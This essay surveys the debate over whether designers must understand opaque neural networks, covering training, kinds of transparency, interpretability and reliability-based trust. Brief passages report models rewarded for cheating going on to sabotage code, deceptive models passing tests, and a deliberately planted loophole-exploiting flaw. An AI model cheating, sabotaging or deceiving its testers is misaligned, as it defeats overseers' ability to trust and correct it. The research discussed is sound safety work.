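# Whether an AI system must be understandable to its designers

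## How a system can work without its makers knowing how

In machine learning, a program gets its behaviour from examples instead of from a programmer's instructions. Chatbots, image classifiers and programs that predict the shapes of proteins are all made this way. As a result, their makers can often show that the systems work without being able to explain how. Some of these systems now also produce proofs, designs and plans that no person can follow. Computer scientists, philosophers, mathematicians and lawyers disagree about how much this matters, and much of the disagreement stems from how people make the systems.

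### Where the numbers come from

In ordinary software, somebody wrote the rule behind each thing the program does. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a food delivery app that lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer put that in. A neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, contains numbers instead of a list of such rules.

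The simplest neural network is the perceptron, which dates from the 1950s. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total passes a threshold and 0 if it doesn't. If there are two inputs, each 0 or 1, and both weights are 1 and the threshold is 1.5, the perceptron computes "and", which means it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. If the threshold is 0.5 instead, it computes "or". Anybody can work out what this network does from its two weights and its threshold.

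Modern networks stack enormous numbers of such units in layers, and nobody sets the weights by hand. People choose an architecture, which fixes how many units there are and how they connect. They also gather data and choose an objective, usually a formula called the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. The weights start at random values. A training program then runs the network on a batch of examples, computes the loss, and calculates whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would lower it. The program shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then moves on to the next batch. Each weight w becomes w − η · ∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η is a small number that sets the step size. Engineers call this gradient descent.

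In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022), the philosopher Eamon Duede describes training as an automated search. Some unknown function f produced the data, and the training program looks for a function f̂ that approximates it, by minimising the average loss over the training data. For a language model, the data is text from across the internet and the desired output is, at first, just the next word. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Developers then train the model further, on narrower data or with rewards for good outputs.

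Training produces a very large file of numbers. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, a Chinese model released in 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them, according to its download page. Looking at them all, at one per second, would take nearly 89,000 years. No person picked any of these values. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of neural networks, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

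In the paper that proposed the imitation game, Alan Turing (1950) suggested that instead of programming an adult mind, one might program something like a child's and then teach it, partly with rewards and punishments. He remarked that the teacher of such a machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He contrasted this with normal computing, where the aim is to have a clear mental picture of the machine's state at each moment. Turing also described learning as a search for a form of behaviour that satisfies the teacher, and thought there were probably a great many satisfactory ones. If many different settings of the weights would do well on the training examples, then a low loss shows that the search found one of them, but not which one.

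People who argue about whether "anyone understands AI" are often talking about two different things, the training process and the trained model. Researchers write readable code to adjust a model's weights, and they know a lot about which changes to that code produce better models. The trained model is the product of that code. *Why does gradient descent matter?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book by the AI-risk writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, suggests that this distinction explains some of the indignation on the subject, because an engineer who hears that nobody understands what goes on inside an AI takes it to mean that nobody understands the training process, which is false. The site is not neutral, since its writers want superintelligence stopped, but the distinction does not depend on their conclusions.

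### What makes a system opaque

People can fail to understand a program for several reasons, and not all of them matter here. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) lists the usual ones: a company may keep its program secret, a user may lack the training to read it, or the computation may be too complex for anybody. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is a black box because its owner does not publish it, though its documentation suggests that it is not especially complicated. Turing wrote a similarly opaque program for the Manchester computer. It was small, and it took any sixteen-figure number and returned another. He defied anyone to predict its outputs for new numbers by watching the earlier ones, but as its writer he could have explained it in full.

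In the dispute about designers, a system is opaque if its makers cannot say how its inputs lead to its outputs, even with full access to its code and parameters. Duede points out that a neural network is completely transparent in a mathematical sense, because every weight can be inspected and a computer can carry out every calculation. But people lack an explanation of what the calculations mean.

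Philosophers studied this problem in computer simulations before deep learning took off. Paul Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the steps that bear on whether the result deserves belief. He called it *essentially* epistemically opaque if the person could never know them all because of the kind of being they are. Since the definition is relative to a knower, a process that is essentially opaque to humans may not be so to a being with a longer life and a better memory.

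Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, distinguish two ways a person can fail to understand a computing process. The person may have no access to its steps, for instance because the machine discards them as it goes, or may have access but be unable to check them all within a human amount of time. Their example of a process that avoids both problems is a program that prints "hello world", written in machine code by someone who already knows how the processor's circuits work. A person can access the steps of a large neural network but can check nowhere near all of them in that time.

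Humphreys's definition is broad. It also covers a program that adds up a trillion bank transactions, which goes through more steps than anyone could survey even though its makers know exactly how it works. Humphreys could reply that which elements count as relevant depends on the kind of process, but the number of steps still can't fully explain why a system is hard to understand. Neither can speed, which Humphreys also mentions. As the philosopher Kathleen Creel points out, even a trivial calculation runs too fast to follow live, but a programmer can read the log afterwards. Her 2020 paper, *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, gives a more precise account by distinguishing three things that one might know about a program.

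Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm: the high-level rule that takes inputs to outputs. Consider a small language model that completes Python code and has to close a piece of quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark, single or double. In OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), researchers report that their model does it by detecting which mark opened the text and repeating it at the end. Someone who knows this has functional transparency for that one behaviour. (The researchers had forced most of the model's weights to zero during training so that such rules would be easier to find.)

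Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code, or here the network, carries out the algorithm. In the same model, one internal channel registers that a quotation mark is present and another registers its kind. A later operation copies the kind from there to the end, skipping the words in between. Someone could know the rule without knowing any of this, or know a great deal about the parts without knowing the rule. Creel notes that in a fairly small image classifier, a patient person could trace every neuron's response to a new picture and correctly predict the label, yet still not know why the network gets pictures right or how much each neuron contributed.

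Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, with particular hardware and data. In one of Creel's examples, none of which involves a neural network, cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics of telescopes carried by balloons and corrupt the data. A fault could similarly change a neural network's stored weight on one machine, or a hospital's software could feed a scan-reading network images with black and white reversed. Even a thorough study of the original weights would reveal neither problem, but a record of that run might.

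Creel argues that a system can have any of the three kinds of transparency without the others. This distinction helps identify what developers don't understand about neural networks. They can log a run, and they know the learning algorithm because they wrote it. But they mostly lack functional transparency about the algorithm that the network *learned*, and a satisfying account of how the weights carry it out. Interpretability research has recovered some such accounts, so opacity comes in degrees. Still, Barez and colleagues wrote in 2026 that "we do not understand how they work" about neural networks in general.

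### Understanding the system and checking its output

Whether people understand a system is a separate question from whether they can check its output, and much confusion comes from treating an answer to one as an answer to both. Four terms from engineering and logic help distinguish them.

A specification is a precise statement of what a system or a solution has to do. For a program that sorts lists, it might require that the output be in ascending order and contain exactly the same items as the input. Without the second requirement, a program that always returns an empty list would meet the specification.

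Testing a system means observing its behaviour on a sample of cases and inferring how it will behave on the rest. A tester might run the sorting program on a thousand lists and find no errors. Developers test a neural network in much the same way, by measuring its accuracy on examples held back from training. The inference is only as good as the sample. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that pre-release test results for general-purpose AI do not reliably predict its usefulness or risk in the real world.

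Verification means establishing, by proof or exhaustive check, that something meets its specification. A proof about the sorting program would cover every possible list, including those no tester thought of, but it would not reveal mistakes in the specification. Verifying a single output is often far easier than verifying the system that produced it.

A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that checks proofs. A person or machine writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the assistant accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules, regardless of where the proof came from. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the theorem they meant, because the assistant will also accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

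With these in hand, the two questions give four combinations.

| | People can check the output | People cannot readily check the output |
|---|---|---|
| The makers understand the system | A hand-written program that finds the factors of a large number; multiplying them together settles the matter | A simple linear regression that forecasts a country's economy ten years ahead |
| The system is opaque | A neural network that emits a proof in a form that Lean can check | A neural network that decides which particle collisions to record and which to throw away |

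Understanding a system does not make its answers right. Anyone can see how much weight the regression gives each factor, but nobody can tell for ten years whether its forecast was any good. The particle filter is a real proposal. Creel describes a group at the Large Hadron Collider that was considering using deep learning to sort collisions. The detectors there register about 600 million collisions a second, and physicists keep around 100 of them. Physicists can test such a filter on simulated collisions beforehand, but they cannot go back and look at what it discarded, which helps explain why some of them called the idea "a nightmare".

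A system can also move between cells depending on how people use its output. Duede describes mathematicians who suspected a link between the geometric and algebraic properties of knots. They trained a network to predict an algebraic property, the signature, from the geometric ones. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, so a link probably existed. By measuring which inputs mattered most to the predictions, they narrowed the search to three geometric quantities, and from those they formulated a conjecture to prove by ordinary means. The network remained opaque, but this didn't matter because no step of the eventual argument relied on it. Duede argues that its opacity would have been a problem if they had wanted to present its predictions as findings in themselves.

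The knot theorists ended up with mathematics that they could follow, but that is not guaranteed. Lean accepts any valid proof, even one a million lines long, and a person who learns that it passed may have no idea why the theorem is true. Such a proof is an opaque solution, meaning an output that people cannot follow, however sure they are that it is correct. A system that people understand can still produce opaque solutions. The programs that work out perfect play in chess endings with a few pieces left use a simple method, counting backwards from checkmate, yet some of their winning lines run to hundreds of moves that grandmasters cannot explain. Conversely, an opaque network may well produce a short, clear proof. An opaque solution leaves people without grasp, which means seeing for oneself how or why something works, well enough to explain it, adapt it and predict it in new cases.

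### Four views

One position is that designers must understand what they build, because otherwise they cannot foresee or rule out behaviour they never intended; Amodei argues along these lines. Another, an application of what philosophers call reliabilism, is that demonstrated reliability is enough, whether or not anyone can say how the system works. Some hold that checking a solution can replace understanding it, so nobody needs to understand a proof or design that passes a sound check. Others hold that a solution nobody understands is unfinished, because people wanted understanding as well as an answer.

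## The view that designers must understand what they build

People who think that designers must understand what they build usually argue from ordinary engineering. The engineers behind an aircraft or a bridge can explain what each part does and why the whole thing should hold up, which is much of why people trust it. The makers of a neural network can't do the same. In *Search versus design* (2020), an essay on the forum LessWrong, Alex Flint develops this argument by asking why human engineers end up with things they understand.

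### Artifacts that come with a story

Flint describes design as a loop of two activities. In construction, an engineer puts materials together and sees what works. In factorization, the engineer rearranges the result into parts that a person can describe briefly and then use without remembering what is inside them. A programmer might start with one long function, then pull out forty lines and label them "finds the lowest point of a curve, given a starting point". From then on, the programmer only has to remember the label. Flint calls such a label a story, and a story is helpful if it is simple and accurate. It is accurate if people can treat the part as though it were that simple, without harm or surprise.

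For Flint, an artifact is comprehensible if it has a helpful story, its parts are also comprehensible, and only a limited amount of "glue" joins them. Someone who doubts the story about a car can open the engine and check the stories about its parts, then the parts of those parts, without having to take in much at once. A tree isn't comprehensible in this sense, since biologists have studied trees for centuries and haven't finished. Neither is a neural network that distinguishes cats from dogs. It has a good story, which is that it takes a picture and returns a label with a probability, and programmers can build things with it on that basis. But nobody knows how to divide the network into parts with stories of their own, so the only way to check its story is to try more pictures.

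Flint classifies machine learning as search, meaning construction without factorization. Training optimizes only for lower loss, which doesn't reward parts that people could describe. Flint expects the result to be a tangle because tangles vastly outnumber tidy solutions. Most possible valid Python programs would fail a code review, and almost any training step from a tidy network would make it less tidy. This counting argument doesn't settle how tangled trained networks really are. Flint allows that natural selection, also a kind of search, produced bodies with distinct organs, presumably because a genome can hold only so much information.

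Flint thinks that tests alone can justify trust in a simple artifact, but not in a sophisticated one. For example, when the US Federal Aviation Administration approves a new aircraft, it relies on both tests and the manufacturer's description of each subsystem and how it works. Similarly, Flint won't copy code from a website into a program without first understanding the code.

A story added after a system is built may not explain what the system does. Flint discusses an experiment in which researchers trained networks for medical diagnosis so that a decision tree, a branching series of simple questions, would approximate their outputs. On one yes-or-no task, the tree and the network agreed on 85 to 90% of test cases. In the rest, the tree gave the opposite answer, so it didn't help explain what the network had done. Flint wants people to produce the artifact and its story together, and proposes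 research on automating design so that it can compete with search. The finished system could be complicated, as long as it came with an accurate manual. This condition is looser than the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's preference for models that people can understand directly.

### A network that sorts numbers

Flint's main example is a program that sorts lists of integers, where a single wrong output would be fatal. The person who needs the program has never heard of sorting algorithms and considers training a neural network. The task suits machine learning unusually well because correct answers are clearly defined, a computer can generate unlimited training examples, and the possible inputs are known.

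Flint wouldn't deploy the network even if it passed every test. The testers would have tried only a finite number of lists, so their results would not show how the network handles longer lists or larger integers than the ones they tried.

Even within those limits, the testers have checked only a tiny fraction of the possible lists. There are 10^60 different lists of twenty numbers between 0 and 999, and a computer that checked a billion of them per second for a century would get through about 3 × 10^18. Random sampling solves much of this problem, because if the network failed on a noticeable fraction of these lists, a large random sample would almost certainly include some failures. But testers who sample only lists of twenty numbers don't learn whether the network works on lists of twenty-one.

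Insertion sort, by comparison, is a simple method that many people use on a hand of cards. The program takes the items one by one and slots each into its place among those it has already sorted. One item on its own is always in order, and if the first k items are in order, then the first k + 1 are in order after the next insertion, so the method works for a list of any length. Someone who has only run it on short lists can be confident about a list of a million because they know how the method works. Nobody has a comparable argument about the network. To get one, Flint would follow integers through the network's layers, write down in rough code what each piece seemed to do, and decide whether the pieces added up to a correct sorting algorithm. In Creel's terms, Flint would be trying to recover functional transparency.

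Programs that people wrote and understood have also failed on long lists. In 2006 the programmer Joshua Bloch reported that the binary search in Java's standard library, a routine for finding an item in a sorted list, broke on lists of more than about a billion items, and that many sorting programs had the same flaw. The code added two positions together to find their midpoint, and on very long lists the sum was too big for the computer's integer format. The flaw had gone unnoticed for about nine years, and a textbook had printed a proof that the same method was correct. The story was inaccurate in Flint's sense, because it ignored the upper limit on the computer's integers. Still, once the failure was discovered, programmers could find the faulty line, say exactly which lists it affected, and fix it.

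The sorting example is simpler than most real cases because "sorted" has an exact specification. There is no such specification for "contains a cat", so even a complete understanding of the cat classifier couldn't prove it right. Flint also accepts that nobody knows how to write a good cat classifier by hand, and that the purpose of machine learning is to solve such problems. So the example supports only the limited conclusion that understanding can give people reasons for confidence that no amount of testing can.

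### Understanding minds before making them

Zack M. Davis's post *What Even Is This Timeline* (2026) discusses the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. This document describes in ordinary English the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. Davis thinks a serious plan for alignment, which means making AI systems do what people actually want, would rest on "a deep mechanistic understanding of both intelligence and human values". The people carrying it out would know what every part of the human brain does and how the parts make up a person, and could write code that does the same work. Anthropic instead relies on what Claude has absorbed about people and morality from predicting internet text.

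Davis worries that developers often guess wrong about what a model will learn from its training. Models that learned harmless biographical facts about Hitler went on to endorse Nazi politics. In another case, developers told models not to cheat on their training tasks but in practice rewarded them for cheating, and the models went on to sabotage code. When the developers told the models that cheating was fine, they didn't go on to sabotage code. It's hard to see how anyone would have predicted these results without running the experiments.

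Davis admits that the serious plan looks completely intractable. It looked that way fifteen years ago too, but so did building human-level AI, and there seemed to be plenty of time. Then developers used gradient descent to build systems that look close to human-level, with hardly any new theory of intelligence. Davis says they won't stop because "you can't argue with success", meaning that people who use Claude all day will not give it up because of a philosophical argument about the next model, not that success proves the developers right. Davis even finds the constitution reassuring compared with an ordinary product specification. A commenter under the follow-up post, *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution*, rejects the original demand as a search for solutions that do not exist.

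Yudkowsky and Soares share Davis's standard, more or less, and think that humanity should stop until it can meet it. They called the second chapter of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, "Grown, Not Crafted". Their example of a crafted AI is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the book's website, they write that its engineers could have given the full meaning of every number in it, and predicted with some confidence how changing one would change its behaviour. (This didn't let the engineers foresee its moves, or they could have beaten Kasparov themselves.)

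They contrast this with a demonstration by the research lab Transluce. A small language model produced the answer that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. The researchers found that some of the places in the network most active on the word "bigger" usually responded to dates, the September 11 attacks or Bible verses. When they suppressed these, the model got the answer right. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration but noted that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program.

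The two writers think intelligence can be understood. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* argues that brains which evolved while people were making hand axes could also design nuclear reactors, so there must be some general pattern to discover. The writers are less sure that any particular language model can be understood, because the same behaviour might come from a thousand different places in the network. Someone could therefore have a good theory of intelligence and still be unable to explain ChatGPT.

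Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes the book's central claim that if anyone builds artificial superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "based on anything remotely like the present understanding of AI", everyone will die. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded an AI company that such critics have attacked, complain that the book relies on parables and analogies instead of evidence.

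"Grown" is also an analogy, and people who aren't arguing for a halt use it too. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), the Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg compares language models to a tomato plant. You can water it and weed around it, but "how on earth does that tomato plant work?" The comparison is apt, but people grew and ate tomatoes for centuries without knowing how the plants worked. The fact that developers grow AI systems shows only that they don't understand them. To conclude that the result would be catastrophic, Yudkowsky and Soares also need the premises that a very capable system might act against people and that people could not recover if it did.

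### How much understanding, and by when

Amodei accepts that AI developers, including his own company, will keep using opaque training to produce systems that are "grown more than they are built", a phrase he credits to his co-founder Chris Olah. He wants researchers to look inside these systems, partly to detect deception. Testers can question a model and watch what it does, but a deceptive model would behave well under test, so Amodei compares this to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He also wants to prevent misuse. Developers can find the tricks that get around a model's safeguards only by trying them one at a time, but if they could see what knowledge the model contains, they might be able to block those tricks systematically.

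When Amodei published his essay in April 2025, he expected that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he called it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work. Anthropic's goal was that by 2027 interpretability would "reliably detect most model problems". Amodei bet that within five to ten years it would be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI. He acknowledged that on these dates the powerful systems could easily arrive first. He wanted more researchers in the field and tighter controls on chip exports to China, which he hoped might give the field another year or two.

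Detecting most problems is a much weaker goal than Flint's or Davis's. Amodei compares it to an MRI scan, and a doctor can find a tumour on a scan without knowing how brains think. Anthropic had already run an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes, and several other teams had to work out what was wrong. More than one succeeded, and some made good use of interpretability tools. The result was encouraging, but these teams knew in advance that the model had a flaw.

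"Designers must understand what they build" can mean at least three things. The strictest version is that people should build only from parts they already understand. Davis's ideal plan and Flint's automated design would both work this way. Applied to all software, the rule would forbid practically every neural network in use, including harmless ones, which is presumably why Flint limits it to sophisticated systems.

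A weaker version of this view lets developers train any model but requires them to understand it before they deploy it. Amodei expects something like the "brain scan" he proposes for models to become a key part of how developers test and release the most capable ones, though he thinks it is too early for governments to require it. Under this version, a dangerous enough model might still do harm inside the company before its release.

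In the third version, today's chatbots can be opaque, but designers must understand AI systems by the time they become very powerful. Amodei and his critics Yudkowsky and Soares all accept some form of this view, but they disagree on how much understanding is enough and what to do if it comes late. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that interpretability is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to where it would need to be, which explains why they want to halt AI development while Amodei wants to speed up interpretability.

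Such a deadline raises a further problem, because researchers have to learn from the weaker systems. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine testing a colleague, Bob, as a future dictator by making him the pretend dictator of a town. He might behave impeccably while the townspeople could still throw him out, but this would reveal little about what he would do with an army. Researchers could study a weak model thoroughly and still need a theory of how its successors will differ.

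### Aircraft, bridges and steam engines

This view relies on a picture of engineering that is mostly accurate for projects where failure would be very serious. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, previously worked as a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and a sensor package for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. His *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* describes how they worked. They knew exactly what the device had to do and what conditions it would meet, and they had models that predicted its performance from the properties of its components. They ran a great many tests and compared the measurements with the models' predictions, rather than only checking for a pass, so that a mismatch would reveal something they had missed. The probe component worked the first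 time, although nobody could test it in the sun's atmosphere beforehand.

Byrnes thinks the analogy with AI fails at the first step, which is writing a specification. A bridge designer can write down how far the bridge may sway under a given load and wind. Nobody could have written an equivalent document for Jeff Bezos in 1994, because he went on to create kinds of business that did not yet exist. An AI that could found and run companies by itself would be valuable because it could do the same. Byrnes still thinks AI developers will eventually need a specification of what the AI wants, and enough understanding to show that it holds in situations nobody can safely test, but he has no idea how to produce either.

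Many technologies worked long before anyone could explain them. Thomas Newcomen built a practical steam engine in 1712, more than a century before physicists developed thermodynamics. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before pharmacologists worked out its main mechanism. In Quanta Magazine (2021), the AI pioneer Yann LeCun described trial and error without much understanding as an adolescent phase that many fields go through. These cases make it hard to accept Amodei's statement that the present ignorance is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", unless he means ignorance about machines this complex and this general.

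Modern engineers don't understand everything they build either. *Nobody knows how the whole system works* (2026), a blog post that draws on the MIT engineering professor Louis Bucciarelli's *Designing Engineers* (1994), makes this point. Flint's account has a good answer to this objection. A programmer can use a database without knowing its internals because other people wrote it and can explain them, so the understanding exists but is spread across many people. Nobody has that kind of understanding of a trained network.

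The examples of steam engines and aspirin need a different answer. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that engineering usually matures through trial and error, and mention early submarines, which often flooded or exploded. Steam boilers also burst and killed people for much of the nineteenth century. Survivors learned from these failures and built better machines. This process requires survivors, however, and Yudkowsky and Soares think a failure with superintelligence may leave none.

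They also doubt that careful monitoring can make up for missing theory. *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* gives the example of the Titan, a tourist submersible with a carbon-fibre hull. Its operator, OceanGate, had fitted the hull with acoustic sensors and strain gauges to warn of a failure. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang on the way up, and the gauges recorded a lasting change in the strain on the hull. Nobody at the company knew that this was an emergency, and it kept diving. The hull imploded in June 2023, killing everyone on board. The sensors had worked, but OceanGate had no theory of carbon-fibre hulls with which to interpret the readings. However, the disaster was also partly due to OceanGate not listening to its own director of marine operations, who had warned that monitoring wasn't enough.

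Whether AI is more like steam engines or the Titan depends largely on how much people can learn from failures they survive. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom a commenter quotes under *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, expects experiments, including failed ones, to teach researchers a great deal about alignment. He accuses Yudkowsky of sliding from the claim that people must get alignment right on the first critical try to the claim that they can learn nothing before it. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that the lessons may not carry over, as with Bob. This dispute hardly matters for systems whose failures are small and reversible, such as a photo sorter, and the case for demanding understanding is weak for them.

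The comparison with aircraft also fails in a way that should worry people who accept opacity. A commenter under the essay *AI as a science and three obstacles to alignment strategies* observes that AI developers can make progress without detailed understanding far more easily than the Wright brothers could. If early aviators didn't understand lift and control, their machines mostly stayed on the ground or crashed. An AI developer who doesn't understand how a model works can still make a more capable one by adding computing power and data.

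Engineers can fail even when they understand what they build. *Irretrievability* recounts how NASA lost contact with its Mars Observer three days before it was due to enter orbit, probably because fuel and oxidiser had leaked into the wrong lines during eleven months in space and then exploded. NASA's engineers knew all the relevant physics and had tested extensively on Earth. The engineers behind the Chernobyl reactor had a written theory of why it should not explode. The essay treats these failures as a reason to hold AI developers to an even higher standard. They are equally a reason to test a system even when there is a good explanation of how it works.

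## The view that demonstrated reliability is enough

Some people think a designer who can't explain a model may still be entitled to rely on it if there is good evidence that it works. Statisticians argued about this well before deep learning became popular.

### Prediction first

In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), Leo Breiman described a split among his fellow statisticians. Suppose they want to predict how many days a patient will stay in hospital, y, from facts about the patient, x₁, x₂ and so on. People in what he called the data modelling culture assume a form for the relationship, often something like y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ plus random noise. They estimate each b from the data and then read it as a fact about the world, such as how many extra days come with each year of age. People in the algorithmic modelling culture assume very little about how x produces y. They look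 for any function that predicts y well, and judge it by its accuracy on patients whose data they didn't use to find it.

Breiman guessed that 98% of statisticians belonged to the data modelling culture, and he thought this was holding the field back. During his years as a consultant, he worked on telling from a chemical's mass spectrum whether it contained chlorine. The standard models failed, but a decision tree that drew on 1,500 yes-or-no questions was right about 95% of the time. People can read a single tree fairly easily, but not a random forest, Breiman's later invention, which takes a vote among many trees. He graded random forests A+ for prediction and F for interpretability.

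He also argued that a readable model can mislead. If there are thirty facts about each patient, there are 142,506 ways to choose five of them for a formula. Many of these formulas may fit the data about equally well but imply that different facts matter. A doctor who sees only one of them gets a clear explanation that may be false.

The statistician David Cox replied, in comments published with the paper, that people often want predictions for conditions unlike those in their data. For example, they might want to know how American cancer rates would change if doctors used X-rays 10% less. Researchers can't test such predictions on a held-back sample, and Cox thought they were shaky without some understanding of the underlying process.

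Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), drew a related lesson from the history of AI in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He wrote that researchers keep building their own knowledge of a problem into their programs. This helps at first, but then progress stalls, and more general methods that use cheaper computing power overtake these programs. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He concluded that "the actual contents of minds are tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that researchers should build methods that can find this complexity rather than write it in themselves.

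The chess example in Sutton's essay is awkward for anyone who wants to use the essay to defend opacity. The example is Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov by searching enormous numbers of positions, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. But Yudkowsky and Soares cite the same machine as an AI whose makers understood it. A general method that relies on computing power can be transparent. Sutton's history shows that hand-coded knowledge tends to lose, but it doesn't show that the winner has to be opaque.

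### An untidy model of an untidy world

Zack Davis had wanted a deep mechanistic theory of minds. A commenter on his post thinks no such theory was ever available, because the world is full of detail that doesn't reduce to anything simpler, and a program that models the world has to contain a lot of that detail.

Part of the case is historical. Early AI researchers wrote rules for manipulating symbols, like those a compiler uses to translate a program. In the commenter's example, a robot is asked to go downstairs and fetch some milk. Even perfect problem-solving rules need a description of the problem to start from, and nobody could write rules that turn raw images of a staircase and a fridge into such a description. Later researchers hand-built expert systems, which copied what a specialist would do in each situation. These were still hard to understand, because people could look up what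 the system did in a given state but not why that was a good idea.

The commenter's main analogy compares language models to office software. The computer scientist Alan Kay has complained that Microsoft's Windows and Office run to some 400 million lines of code, and he blames bad engineering. TeX, a typesetting program popular with mathematicians, does much of what Word does with a tiny fraction of the code, but it is small because its users have to learn its rules and write their documents to fit. Word lets people put a spreadsheet or a picture almost anywhere, so its programmers had to allow for all the combinations. A language model has to cope with whatever people write, and people never agreed to follow a system. The commenter therefore expects the model to be a giant library of special cases. Any short description of it would describe how it was trained, by gradient descent on a certain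 architecture with prediction as the objective.

Flint also expects trained networks to be tangled, but for a different reason. A better method of construction might find a tidy network if the tangles arise because tangled solutions outnumber tidy ones, but no method will if they arise because the world itself is tangled. The commenter takes the same view of the brain. Someone who fully understood a brain region would know what it had learned to predict and which other regions it fed, which is about as much as engineers know about a language model.

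Another commenter objected to the analogy with Word. Word's programmers rely on a fairly small number of simple, recurring ideas, and someone who knows these can change one part of the program without memorising the rest. Nobody can do this with an arbitrary part of a large language model, let alone write one by hand. The objection seems right on this point, because size alone doesn't make each piece of a program hard to explain, as with the program that adds up a trillion bank transactions.

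A third reader pointed out that researchers sometimes find clean mathematical structure inside a network, for example in how some language models represent the days of the week. The first commenter answered that the whole network may still have no short description. This is possible. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of binary digits have a description more than ten digits shorter than themselves, so most long strings cannot be shortened much. But a trained network is far from a random string, and only research on actual networks can show how much of one people can summarise.

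The same reader said that accepting the argument would make them feel worse about AI that is smarter than people, because nobody could ever understand it well enough to trust it in that position. The commenter replied that there are ways to align AI without knowing precisely how it works, but didn't describe them. Engineers might be able to show that training will produce a result within an acceptable range, even if they can't predict that result the way they predict a rocket's position. The worried reader has the stronger argument. If nobody can understand these systems, that doesn't show they are safe without being understood, and it gives anyone who also accepts Yudkowsky and Soares's premises a stronger reason to stop building them.

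### Medicines that nobody could explain

A defender of opaque systems therefore needs a positive reason to trust them, and medicine offers a familiar one. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that doctors have long relied on treatments without knowing how they work. His examples include aspirin and lithium, which psychiatrists have prescribed as a mood stabiliser for decades although researchers remain unsure why it helps. Evidence that patients do better on lithium justifies the prescription. London thinks hospitals should judge diagnostic software the same way, by asking whether anyone has validated it for the task. If they insist on an explanation and end up with a less accurate system, patients may suffer.

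London also warns against relying too heavily on medical theories, which are often incomplete or wrong. In the 1980s, for example, doctors gave certain drugs to heart attack survivors because irregular heartbeats predicted sudden death and the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats. In 1989 a large randomised trial found that patients on two of these drugs died more than twice as often as patients on a placebo. Evidence of how patients fared on the drugs would have been a better guide for the doctors than their theory of why the drugs should work.

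But a drug trial tests one substance, at known doses, for one condition, and it can still miss a lot. Doctors gave aspirin to children for decades before researchers linked it, around 1980, to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness. Software companies change their products far more often than drug companies change their drugs, and each change weakens the earlier evidence. It isn't clear what a trial of a general-purpose chatbot would involve. London's argument is much more convincing for a program that reads one kind of scan.

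### What a good track record consists of

Philosophers have tried to say more exactly what makes an opaque process trustworthy. In 1979 Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs, even if the believer doesn't know how the process works. Durán and Formanek borrow his example of an espresso machine, in which a good cup makes another good cup tomorrow more likely if the machine is reliable, but is just luck if it isn't.

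Durán and Formanek call their version computational reliabilism. It holds that a belief about the results of a simulation is justified if it comes from a reliable simulation. Goldman requires the process that produces a belief to be reliable, but he doesn't require anyone to show that it is. Durán and Formanek are stricter in one respect, because they think that scientists who rely on a method of checking simulations owe some reason to trust that method. That reason may depend on further methods, and they admit that they can't say where this chain ends.

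They list four grounds for trusting a simulation:

- **Verification and validation.** In this field, verification means checking that the program correctly solves the equations it is based on, which need not involve a full proof. Validation means comparing the results with measurements of the real world.
- **Robustness.** If quite different models give the same result, it is less likely to be a quirk of one of them. One team simulated an epidemic in Italy in two ways, once with individual people and their contacts, and once with whole populations linked by travel. The two simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the second had 5 to 10% more of the population falling ill.
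- **Track record.** This includes the past successes and failures of the techniques that went into the simulation, as well as its own.
- **Expert knowledge.** Experts choose the assumptions and judge whether the results are plausible. This is a rather weak ground by itself, since experts can be idiosyncratic, but climate scientists lean on it heavily because they have little data for validation.

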